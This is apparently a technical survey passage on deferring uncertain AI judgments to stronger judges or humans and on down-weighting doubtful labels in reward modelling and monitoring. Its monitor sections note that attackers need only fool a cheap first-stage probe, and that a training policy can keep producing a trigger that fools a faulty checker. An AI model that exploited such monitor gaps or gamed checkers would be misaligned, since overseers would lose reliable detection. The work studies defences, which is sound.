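Suppose the first judge defers a share $d$ of all cases. On those cases, the first judge would have been right with probability $a_1$, and the second is right with probability $a_2$. Verdicts on the remaining cases don't change, so overall accuracy rises by $d(a_2 - a_1)$. Deferral is worthwhile if

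$$d\,(a_2 - a_1) > C$$

where $C$ is the added cost per case scored, in the same units as errors. For example, a judge that defers 100 of 1,000 cases, with $a_1$ at 60% and $a_2$ at 80%, avoids 20 errors. If an error costs $50 and a review costs $5, the developer saves $1,000 and spends $500. At $12 per review, deferral loses money. When every review costs the same, $d$ cancels out, and the difference in accuracy only has to exceed the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error.

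A second judge can therefore be useful even if it is worse overall than the first. A better one may add little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and language-model judges often make the same mistakes as each other.

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, apply the same reasoning to a chain of a small model, a large model and a human expert. They choose the cutoffs that minimise

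$$R = P(\text{error without referral}) + \lambda_c\,E[\text{compute cost}] + \lambda_a\,P(\text{referral to the expert})$$

If $\lambda_a$ is 0.1, ten referrals are penalized as much as one error, so (leaving compute aside) the chain should refer a case when its chance of error is above 10%. The formula has no separate term for the expert's own mistakes, so $\lambda_a$ has to account for them. If the expert gets 29% of referred cases wrong, $\lambda_a$ should be at least 0.29.

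### Learning to defer

A plain confidence cutoff ignores who takes over. That works if the second judge is about equally good on every kind of case, but it can send the wrong ones if not. Suppose reviewers have time for 100 of these 200 cases:

| Kind of case | Number | First judge right | Second judge right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 100 | 70% | 65% |
| Messages in slang | 100 | 80% | 95% |

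A cutoff on calibrated confidence sends the chemistry questions to the second judge, because the first judge is less sure about them, and this reduces the number of correct verdicts by 5. Sending the slang questions to the second judge increases it by 15.

*Learning to defer* trains the first model with a record of the second judge's verdicts, so that it can learn where each is stronger. If $\kappa$ is the cost of a review relative to an error, the best rule is to defer case $x$ when

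$$P(\text{second judge right} \mid x) - P(\text{first judge right} \mid x) > \kappa$$

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, compared this approach with *rejection learning*, in which a model learns to hand over cases without adapting to the judge who receives them. They tested three types of decision-maker as the second judge. At each deferral rate, the model that learned to defer was more accurate. The best of these models also beat both the decision-maker alone and a model that never deferred. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) later proposed a training loss designed to produce the best deferral rule when minimised with enough data.

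The method needs both judges' verdicts on the same labelled cases, which can be expensive when the second judge is a person. It also usually treats the second judge's ability as fixed.

### People and an AI fact-checker

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested deferral to people. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's language model, Gemini, each with a high-quality human label of "accurate" or "inaccurate". They ran an AI rater 50 times on each sentence. In each run, it split the sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a rating. The most common rating was its verdict, and the share of valid runs that gave that rating was its confidence.

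The human raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. In the first round, 475 people rated the sentences without help, giving an average of 5.5 usable ratings per sentence. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes 80.6%.

Jain and colleagues then kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority otherwise. This deferred 280 sentences.

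| Who gives the verdict | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 deferred sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Human majority alone | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, deferring to people without help | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI, deferring to people who see its evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

The gain condition reproduces these results. The deferred share is 280 of 1,918 cases, or 14.6%. Multiplying it by the 10.8-point difference between people and the AI gives a gain of 1.6 points, which raises 87.7% to 89.3%. With evidence, the difference is 24.0 points and the gain is 3.5 points, for a total of 91.2%. Rounding can account for the remaining 0.1-point discrepancy.

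On the other 1,638 sentences, the same figures imply that the AI was right about 92% of the time and the human majority about 82%, so deferring those as well would have made the results worse. People helped because their accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences where the AI was unsure.

Deferring to unassisted people produced a statistically significant gain, and a range of cutoffs below 0.74 outperformed the AI alone. But Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new sentences.

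### Over-reliance on the AI's verdict

Jain and colleagues tested whether to show reviewers everything the AI found, including its verdict. Of ten separate groups, one worked without help and the others saw different parts of the AI's output, such as its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict or confidence.

On the deferred sentences, only the combination of search results and quotations significantly improved individual raters' accuracy, to 73.3%. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

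Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did better still when the AI was right, at 86%. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help. Their *over-reliance* on the AI led them to make mistakes they might have avoided alone. Adding the confidence score didn't prevent this, even though the score was fairly well calibrated and the raters had read warnings that the AI could be wrong.

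Deferral makes this problem worse because it selects the cases where the AI is most often wrong. Let $q$ be the AI's accuracy on the cases people see. If its verdict raises their accuracy by $h$ when it is right and lowers it by $l$ when it is wrong, the net change is

$$q\,h - (1 - q)\,l$$

Here $h$ is 14.7 points (86% against 71.3%) and $q$ is 60.5%, so showing the verdict does harm overall if $l$ is above 22.5 points. If $q$ were 87.7%, as it is over all the sentences, showing the verdict would help overall with the same $h$, even if raters misjudged every sentence the AI got wrong. A display can therefore do well in a test on a whole dataset but be a poor choice for deferred cases.

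One group of raters saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. This avoided over-reliance on the AI, but it also didn't help when the AI was right. The display had twice as much text as the next longest one, and raters may have ignored it.

### Why help faded with practice

In a later round, the same pool of raters had more experience, and showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference on the deferred sentences. Showing them the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Individuals without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and deferring to them gave 90.3% accuracy overall.

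Experienced raters can probably find much of the same evidence themselves, so the AI's search helps them less. A wrong verdict from the AI can still mislead them, and they start with more correct answers that it could change to wrong ones.

Practice may also explain part of the 91.3% result, because that round was open to people who had taken part before. The comparison of ten displays used separate groups, so its 73.3% is cleaner evidence that the quotations helped. A developer who sets a cutoff and chooses a display for new reviewers should test both again after those reviewers have gained experience, because $a_2$ will have changed.

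### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

A larger model is faster than a person, so it can act as the second judge during training. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters to compare pairs of answers, and sent the pairs farthest from its training data, as measured by $u$, to DeepSeek-R1. As a control, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Test set | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, unfamiliar pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
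|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Dividing each gain by the share of pairs sent gives an estimate of $a_2 - a_1$, which is rough because the averages give each category of question equal weight. On RewardBench, the judge was about 20 points better than the reward model on the 9.2% of pairs with the highest $u$, but only about 1 point better on the 57.5% with the lowest. Most of the benefit therefore came from a small share of the calls. On RM-Bench, where the reward model was much weaker, the judge's advantage was about 30 points on the 44% of pairs with the highest $u$ and about 11 points on the rest.

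Unfamiliar pairs also took the judge longer. With 24.1% of RewardBench sent to the judge, the run took 540 seconds when pairs were chosen by $u$ and 361 seconds when they were chosen at random. Choosing by $u$ was still more efficient, reaching 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random choice needed 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

### Why ambiguous pairs gain little

Xu and colleagues used $u$ instead of the gap between the two answers' scores because a small gap may mean that people's preferences are split. Suppose 55% of people prefer the first answer. A judge that picks it agrees with a randomly chosen person 55% of the time, and a judge that picks the other answer agrees 45% of the time. Even if the first judge always picks the less popular answer, deferring to a second judge can raise agreement by at most 10 percentage points. If 95% of people prefer the first answer, the possible gain is 90 points.

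This argument is theoretical. The experiments compared $u$ with random choice, not with a cutoff on close scores, so they don't show how much the argument matters in practice.

### What the stronger judge did for the trained model

In training, the policy wrote four answers to each prompt. Xu and colleagues set the advantage of answer $i$ to its average reward difference from the other three:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{j \neq i} (r_i - r_j)$$

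The reward model supplied the difference for familiar pairs. For the others, DeepSeek-R1 supplied +2 if answer $i$ was better, −2 if it was worse and 0 for a tie. A single call to DeepSeek-R1 can therefore turn almost no update into a strong one. For example, if the reward model gives an answer differences of +0.5, −0.2 and −0.4, the advantage is −0.03. If the last pair goes to DeepSeek-R1 instead, and it rates this answer better, −0.4 becomes +2 and the advantage becomes +0.77.

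Deferral had little effect on the trained policy. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark where a language model compares answers with those of an older GPT-4, the policy won 24.5% of comparisons before training and 28.1% after training with the reward model alone. It won 29.8% when 18.3% of pairs, chosen by $u$, went to DeepSeek-R1, and 28.5% when a similar share was chosen at random. The confidence intervals extend about 2 points either way and overlap. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rates adjusted for answer length were 25.4% with the reward model alone, 26.5% with pairs chosen by $u$ and 26.0% with pairs chosen at random. Choosing by $u$ gave the highest win rate on both benchmarks, but the differences are too small to be sure of a benefit.

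Other experiments suggest that a more accurate overseer improves training less than its test results imply. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker when both classified answers, but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Another system, which applied rules first and then a model, added 2.3 points and lengthened training by 25.7%.

### Rechecking only rejections

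A developer who knows that a checker's errors are mostly in one type of verdict can defer only verdicts of that type. Rule-based maths checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so *TinyV* sends only their rejections to a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Two larger models judged 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers from one dataset to be correct, and a manual check of 200 answers they had judged correct confirmed 199.

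The second check added only 6% to the cost of training. It raised one policy's average accuracy across four maths benchmarks by 2.6 points and another's by 2.8. Most of the first policy's improvement came from a benchmark with hard-to-verify answers, where its accuracy rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. Its scores on the other three changed by about 1 point or less. The training questions were also ones on which the rule-based checker was known to make mistakes, so the gains may be smaller with ordinary datasets.

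Unlike correcting for known error rates, rechecking can also restore a signal to groups in which every answer got the same verdict. Early in *TinyV*'s experiments, the rule-based checker found no right answer for 50% of prompts, compared with 35% for the larger models.

The risk is that the second model accepts wrong answers. Let $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ be the rule-based checker's false-positive and false-negative rates. If the second model accepts a share $\gamma$ of the right answers it sees and a share $\beta$ of the wrong ones, J changes by

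$$\gamma\,\rho^- - \beta\,(1 - \rho^+)$$

If a rule-based checker has 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, and the second model recovers 80% of the right answers it rejects, J rises as long as the second model accepts fewer than 8.3% of the wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi note that *TinyV* doesn't report how often its small model accepts wrong answers. Even a low rate could matter if the policy learns which wrong answers the small model accepts.

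### Buying labels for selected problems

When a developer has no answer key, they sometimes use the policy's most common answer to each problem instead. Training on these majority answers can collapse, because each wrong one makes the same mistake more common. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied what happens if the developer can buy the correct answers to 20% of the problems.

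They measure how much a label would change the update. Let $A$ be the list of advantages for a group of answers under the correct label, and $\tilde{A}$ the list under the majority label. The value of buying the label is

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert_2$$

Suppose the policy answers a problem eight times, giving "12" five times, "15" twice and "9" once. If 12 is correct, requesting the label changes nothing and $s$ is 0. If the correct answer is one the policy never gave, every true advantage is zero and $s$ is 2.8. If 15 is correct, $s$ is 5.3, because the majority label rewards five wrong answers and penalises two right ones. The votes are split the same way in all three cases, so uncertainty alone isn't enough to tell which label is worth requesting.

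The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

| Correct labels used | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, where answers varied most | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20%, with the highest true $s$ | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20%, full method of Wang and colleagues | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
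| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

For two of the three models, getting labels for the cases where the policy's answers varied most was no better than choosing cases at random. The true $s$ was a better guide for the two larger models, but calculating it requires the correct labels. Wang and colleagues therefore trained small classifiers to predict which majority answers were wrong and how much correcting them would matter.

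The full method does better partly because it makes better choices about which labels to buy, and partly because it drops problems with doubtful majority answers and gives less weight to the majority answers it keeps. In a separate test, the simpler methods improved when they trained only on the labels they had bought, so removing bad majority labels accounts for some of the gain.

### Two-stage monitors

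Deferral also makes it cheaper to monitor a model in use. A separate classifier can be expensive. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter inputs for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. A *probe* costs far less because it is a small classifier that reads the internal activations the monitored model already produces while processing a prompt.

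The Anthropic team used a cheap first stage to pass harmless-looking prompts and sent the rest to a classifier built from their largest model. If the stages cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per prompt and a share $f$ of harmless prompts reaches the second, the average cost is

$$c_1 + f\,c_2$$

This calculation leaves out attacks because they are rare. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the second stage and $f$ is 5%, the two stages together cost 5.1% as much as checking every prompt with the larger classifier. In tests on requests about biological weapons, the best two-stage systems cut costs more than tenfold with little loss of performance. Latency increased only for prompts that reached the second stage.

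Some two-stage systems did slightly better than the large classifier alone, because the first stage removed more of the large classifier's false positives than of its correct detections. But an attack that the first stage clears never reaches the second. If the first stage catches 95% of attacks and the second catches 90% of those it receives, the system catches 85.5%. An attacker only has to fool the weaker first-stage classifier, and Cunningham and colleagues hadn't tested their system against people trying to do so.

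In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used two cutoffs on a probe's score to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Prompts below the lower cutoff passed, those above the upper cutoff counted as attacks, and those in between went to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

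The two judges had different strengths. Flash wrongly flagged 14.1% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, compared with 6.7% for the probe. It also missed 8.7% of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), while the probe missed 2.4%. But Flash missed 13.5% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, compared with 26.3% for the probe.

Beyond a certain point, deferring more prompts raised the error, because the probe judged the added cases better than the second judge did. A more expensive second judge didn't necessarily help either. Combining the probe with Flash worked better than combining it with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost Kramár and colleagues examined.

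### Confident mistakes during training

During training, the policy can come to act as the attacker. If the first judge confidently but wrongly approves an output, the output never reaches the second judge and training reinforces it. Deferring cases with high $u$ may catch some of these outputs that a cutoff on the score would miss, because an unfamiliar output can have a high $u$ even if its score is extreme.

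Regular checks by a trusted judge can help whether or not the first judge is confident, but they may have to be frequent. Gupta and Joshi report on experiments by Egashira and colleagues that replaced a faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker every 10 steps turned a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it every 2 steps. Even then, the policy kept producing the trigger that fooled the faulty checker.

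### Reviewers' time and late verdicts

Human review is slow even when it improves accuracy. In the first round of the fact-checking study, people gave about 25 ratings an hour. At that rate, collecting 5.5 ratings for each of the 280 deferred sentences would take about 61 hours and add 30 correct verdicts, or roughly two hours per additional correct verdict. Raters who saw evidence gave about 15 ratings an hour, so the same number of ratings would take them about 104 hours, but they added 67 correct verdicts, or about an hour and a half each.

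A monitor that deferred 1% of a million replies a day would need about 2,200 hours of rating a day by the same method. If more cases arrive than reviewers can handle, the backlog grows, so the reviewers' capacity sets the cutoff in practice. The developer should then prioritize the cases where an hour of review is expected to prevent the most harm, which aren't always the most uncertain ones.

A model used as the second judge also has limited capacity. Xu and colleagues' judge accepted 200 requests a minute, so the 21,363 comparisons they sent it in their largest training run needed at least 107 minutes. Sending all 117,000 or so would have taken almost ten hours.

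Waiting for human raters is rarely practical during reinforcement learning. If a detector defers 5% of a batch of 1,024 outputs, collecting 5.5 ratings for each deferred output takes about 11 hours of work before the update. The developer can spread the work over many raters, leave the deferred outputs out of the update (which amounts to abstention), or use the first judge's verdict for now. A late verdict is less useful for training the policy directly, because the policy has changed by then and may no longer write anything like that output.

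Late verdicts can still improve the overseer. Xu and colleagues suggest adding them to the reward model's training data, and Fanconi and van der Schaar use each expert answer to adjust their cutoffs. But verdicts on deferred cases don't reveal the first judge's confident mistakes. In the fact-checking study, about 125 of the AI's 236 errors were of this kind. To find them, a developer also has to send reviewers a random sample of the cases the first judge was sure about. In that study, a sample of 100 such cases would have contained about eight mistakes.

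## Down-weighting: letting uncertain cases count for less

When no second judge is good enough or fast enough, a developer can keep the first overseer's verdict but reduce its influence on training. Down-weighting adjusts each case separately, whereas correcting for known error rates adjusts every verdict in the same way. A *soft label* changes the target, so the model learns to predict 0.6 instead of 1, while a *sample weight* keeps the target at 1 and multiplies the loss for that case by a number such as 0.2.

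### Soft labels and sample weights on one pair

Suppose a judge gives the first of two answers a probability $p$ of 0.6 of being the better one. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the model in training currently gives the same answer. A reward model computes $\rho$ from the gap between its two scores. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a policy on pairs without a separate reward model. Its score for an answer depends on how much more probable the answer has become than under the reference copy. The two losses are

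$$L_{soft} = -p\log\rho - (1-p)\log(1-\rho), \qquad L_{weight} = -w\log\rho$$

The soft label pushes the gap between the scores with strength $p - \rho$, and the weight pushes it with strength $w(1-\rho)$. Positive values favour the first answer.

| Model's current $\rho$ | Ordinary label of 1 | Soft label of 0.6 | Label of 1, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.60 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
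| 0.80 | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.35 | +0.01 |

The first updates are equal because the weight is $2p - 1$. (With rewards of +1 and −1, the same weight turns a verdict into a linear penalty.) The soft label stops raising the model's probability once it reaches 0.6 and lowers it if it goes higher. The weighted loss keeps raising it, so with enough training the pair ends up where an ordinary pair would, unless other cases counteract it.

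A soft label of 0.6 suits a pair on which 60% of people prefer the first answer, because the model should learn that split. If one answer is correct but the judge can't tell which, the same label trains the model to stay unsure, even when it could have learned better from clearer cases. Soft labels and down-weighting differ most when the judge is completely uncertain, because a soft label of 0.5 pulls the two answers' scores together, while a weight of zero has no effect on them.

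Developers can get the 0.6 from people or from a language-model judge. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the share of annotators who preferred each answer. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists three ways to get the number from a judge: repeated verdicts, token probabilities, or a number that the judge outputs directly.

### Clamped probabilities in Constitutional AI

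Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used a language model instead of human raters to judge harmlessness. The model read a conversation, two replies and one of 16 written principles, then assigned each reply a probability of being the less harmful one. Anthropic used these probabilities as soft labels to train a reward model. They gave much better results than labels of 0 and 1, probably because they were fairly well calibrated.

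Anthropic also had the judge reason step by step before answering. The reasoning usually included a verdict on which reply was better, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated. Anthropic therefore *clamped* them, replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest end of the range. A range of 20% to 80% improved results slightly, and 40% to 60% improved them further and became the final setting. Without clamping, the trained policy gave more extreme responses. The paper reports these differences qualitatively, without figures.

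Since nearly all the probabilities were at the ends of the scale, clamping turned them into two labels, 0.4 and 0.6. That lowers the confidence of every verdict by about the same amount, so it can't single out the doubtful ones. Clamping does limit the rewards, because a reward model that predicts 0.6 has a gap of only 0.41 between its two scores, compared with 4.6 for one that predicts 0.99.

### Better overseers, worse policies

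Soft labels can work less well when they train a policy directly. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compared three versions of DPO, with probabilities from Google's PaLM 2-L as the labels. The first rounded each probability $p$ to a yes or no, the second used it as a soft label, and the third multiplied the score gap inside the loss by $2p - 1$. Early in training, this multiplier acts much like weighting each sample by $2p - 1$. The table shows how often each policy's answers beat those of PaLM 2-L.

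| Prompts | Yes-or-no label | Soft label | Scaled by $2p-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful conversation | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless conversation | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plans, without the most confident labels | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Plans, with mostly low-confidence labels | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |

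Soft labels did worst on the three sets of plans, where more of the labels were in the middle of the scale. Yet the policies trained on soft labels were the best on average at predicting which of two answers the judge would prefer. The paper's explanation is that a policy has to write one good answer, while a soft label trains it to match a distribution of preferences. If mediocre answers are common in the data, matching that distribution can make a mediocre answer the most probable one.

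This fits the results of Constitutional AI, which successfully used soft labels to train an overseer. An overseer needs accurate probabilities. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that the usual loss harms calibration by treating confidences of 0.51 and 0.99 as the same label. They recommend the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted and stated probabilities, which distinguishes the two confidences.

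The gains from scaling may be smaller elsewhere. PaLM 2-L both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the win rates partly measure agreement with its preferences. It also gave most pairs in the original conversation and summary datasets a confidence of at least 0.95, so the researchers had to create new pairs with less certain labels.

### Ties

Many developers leave out pairs with no clear winner. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that Meta did so when it trained Llama 3 with DPO. They tested what happens when such pairs stay in. In their translation tests, they had a model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie.

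Adding the ties to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better version as the winner, made the translations worse. Chen and colleagues then gave the loss a third outcome. In one version, the probability of a win is $\sigma(d - \alpha)$, where $d$ is the score gap and $\sigma(z)$ is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. They set $\alpha$ to $\ln 3$, which gives two equally good answers a 50% chance of a tie. For a tied pair, the push on the gap is

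$$\sigma(\alpha - d) - \sigma(\alpha + d)$$

The loss has no effect when the scores are equal and otherwise moves them closer together, much like a soft label of 0.5. Policies trained with this loss on clear pairs and ties performed about as well as those trained with DPO on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to the reference copy.

The model trained only on clear pairs gave most ties a preference probability near 0 or 1. Used as a classifier, it recognised 33% of ties and 87% of clear pairs in new data. The model trained with ties as a third outcome recognised 72% of ties and 75% of clear pairs. A developer who drops uncertain pairs may therefore get an overseer that makes confident judgments about such pairs.

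### Weights in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a weight usually multiplies an answer's advantage. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to predict a range for each reward and convert the width of that range into a noise variance $n_i$. If $v$ is the variance of the group's rewards minus the average noise variance, the new advantage is

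$$\tilde{A}_i = \frac{v}{v + n_i} \cdot \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sqrt{v}}$$

In their example, a prompt asks for a brief tip. The reward model scores a good answer 8 and a long, repetitive one 20, and the four answers average 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the repetitive one +1.66. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the repetitive answer and 1 for the others. The repetitive answer's advantage then falls to +0.40, but the good answer's also falls, to −0.22. The good answer's advantage stays negative because the unreliable score of 20 still counts fully in the average, and it falls because the formula now divides by a smaller number. Leaving out that score would lower the average to 5.3 and make the good answer's advantage positive. Pan and colleagues' experiments cover only the reward model's predictions, so they don't show whether the weights improve a policy.

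Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, train a model that writes its own questions, answers them and judges the answers. They weight each answer by the product of the question's quality score, the model's confidence in that score and its confidence in its judgment of the answer. The weight never falls below 0.1, so every case keeps some influence. In one example, the judge leans towards accepting a wrong answer about filling a leaking tank, and the low weight makes the update about a seventh as large as the one for a well-judged answer.

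The paper's confidence measure may miss many doubtful verdicts. It divides the entropy of the next-token probabilities by the highest entropy possible for the whole vocabulary, then subtracts the result from 1. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a judge split evenly between two verdicts still gets a confidence of 0.94 on that token, and averaging over the rest of its text can hide the split further. The results are also weak evidence for the method because the reported gains are hard to believe. For example, one model with 0.6 billion parameters went from 44% to 95% on MMLU.

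*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives less weight to the policy's majority answers when they could easily change with another sample of answers. This deals with bad luck in sampling, but if the policy's most common answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes the wrong majority more stable and increases its weight.

### A weak checker that helped as a vote weight

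Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, provide the most direct comparison of soft and hard handling. They train policies on maths problems without an answer key, as follows:

1. The policy writes 64 answers to a problem.
2. A small language model writes a Python program that tries to solve the problem independently, using the policy's reasoning as a hint.
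3. An answer passes if it matches the program's output. A passing answer gets $\omega$ votes and any other answer gets one.
4. The answer with the most votes becomes the label. In training, the policy gets a reward of 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise.

With $\omega = 1$, this is plain majority voting. A very large $\omega$ acts as a hard filter, because only passing answers then affect the result. Liao and colleagues got their largest gain with $\omega = 5$, and $\omega = 2$ did almost as well.

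Weighted voting beat majority voting in all 15 comparisons, which covered five policies on three benchmarks. Average accuracy rose by 1.5 to 2.9 points. Some of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so the consistency is more convincing than any single result. In a separate test of different weights on AIME 2024, moderate weights generally helped and only the hard filter made the results worse.

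The checker was poor: on answers from three of the policies, only 25%, 39% and 38% of those it passed were right. For the first policy, the reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 13% of all answers were right, and that the checker passed 52% of the right ones and 24% of the wrong ones. J is therefore about 0.28, and a pass nearly doubles the chance that an answer is right, from 13% to 25%. That is too little to settle a question alone, but it is still useful alongside the number of votes.

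Two invented problems show how a filter can go wrong. Other answers are left out.

| | Answers | Passed | Majority vote | Weighted vote, $\omega = 5$ | Hard filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, right answer | 18 | 9 | 18 | **54** | **9** |
| Problem 1, wrong answer | 24 | 4 | **24** | 40 | 4 |
| Problem 2, right answer | 30 | 2 | **30** | **38** | 2 |
| Problem 2, wrong answer | 4 | 3 | 4 | 16 | **3** |

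On the first problem, the checker correctly overrules a popular wrong answer with both the filter and the weighted vote. On the second, it can't confirm most of the right answers and passes three wrong ones. The filter then discards 28 votes for the right answer, and a margin of one pass decides the label, while the weighted vote still reflects the large difference in popularity. Such a failure is plausible because the checker did not pass 41% to 59% of right answers across the three policies.

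The weights in this experiment determine the label, and the reward is still either 0 or 1. The result therefore supports combining weak evidence before making a decision, which isn't quite the same as shrinking the update for an uncertain case.

A checker can also be too weak to help. With a checker of 0.5 billion parameters, average accuracy for one small policy was 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for majority voting. The checker often wrote a program that just printed the policy's answer, so a pass was no evidence that the answer was right.

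### Which cases lose influence

Down-weighting can remove useful cases because cases that are hard for an overseer are often hard for the policy too. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Weighting cases by the verifier's reliability would protect the policy from many errors but also concentrate training on problems the policy can probably already solve. Wei and colleagues partly offset this by choosing more questions that the policy gets right about half the time. In preference data, a confidence near 0.5 may also mean that both answers are good, and choosing between them can be especially informative.

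Rare violations can receive too little weight for a similar reason. Suppose a batch contains 100 violations of a common kind with weights of 0.9, and 10 of a rare kind with weights of 0.2 because the overseer has seen few examples. The rare kind makes up 9.1% of the violations but only 2.2% of the total weight. The policy then learns little about avoiding the rare kind, and it is penalised less for violations that the overseer finds hard to recognise. Setting a minimum weight limits this effect. A developer who can identify the kinds could instead fix each kind's share of the total weight and use confidence only to divide that share among its cases.

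Confident mistakes keep their full influence. If an overseer is wrong on a share $e$ of cases, and its wrong and right verdicts have average weights of $w_e$ and $w_c$, errors make up this share of the total weight:

$$\frac{e\,w_e}{e\,w_e + (1-e)\,w_c}$$

Weighting reduces the influence of errors only if the average weight on wrong verdicts, $w_e$, is lower than the average weight on right ones, $w_c$. If 10% of verdicts are wrong, weights of $w_e = 0.3$ and $w_c = 0.9$ reduce the errors' share of the total weight to 3.6%. If the overseer is more confident when it is wrong, with $w_e = 0.9$ and $w_c = 0.6$, their share rises to 14.3%. Developers can check which weight is lower on a few hundred labelled cases before training, but the result can change later. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% as the policies producing the answers got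 stronger.

### Rescaling the weights

Weights below 1 shrink the whole update as well as changing each case's share of it. To undo the shrinking, a developer can divide every weight by the batch's average weight. If half the cases have a weight of 1 and half have 0.2, the average is 0.6 and the rescaled weights are 1.67 and 0.33. Clear cases then count for more than in ordinary training, so any confident mistakes among them do more harm.

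Rescaling also makes the weights purely relative. If every case in a batch has a weight of 0.2, all the weights become 1 and the policy gets a full update from verdicts the overseer doubts. Dividing by an average over many batches avoids most of this problem, because an unusually uncertain batch still produces a smaller update. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, has a similar effect without explicit rescaling, since it divides each update by the typical size of recent ones.

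Neither method restores the lost information. A common estimate of how many equally weighted cases a batch is worth is

$$n_{eff} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If half of 100 cases have a weight of 1 and the other half have a weight of 0.2, the effective sample size is about 69, whether or not the developer rescales the weights. The updates are therefore noisier than those from 100 equally weighted cases.

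In GRPO, a developer who gives a whole group the same weight has to apply it to the advantages, because it would cancel out if applied to the rewards, as the correction for known error rates does. Under Pan and colleagues' formula, a group whose answers are all equally uncertain gets its ordinary advantages multiplied by $\sqrt{v}/s$, where $s$ is the group's standard deviation. Such a group therefore has less influence than a reliable one, and rescaling each group's advantages to their ordinary size would undo this reduction.

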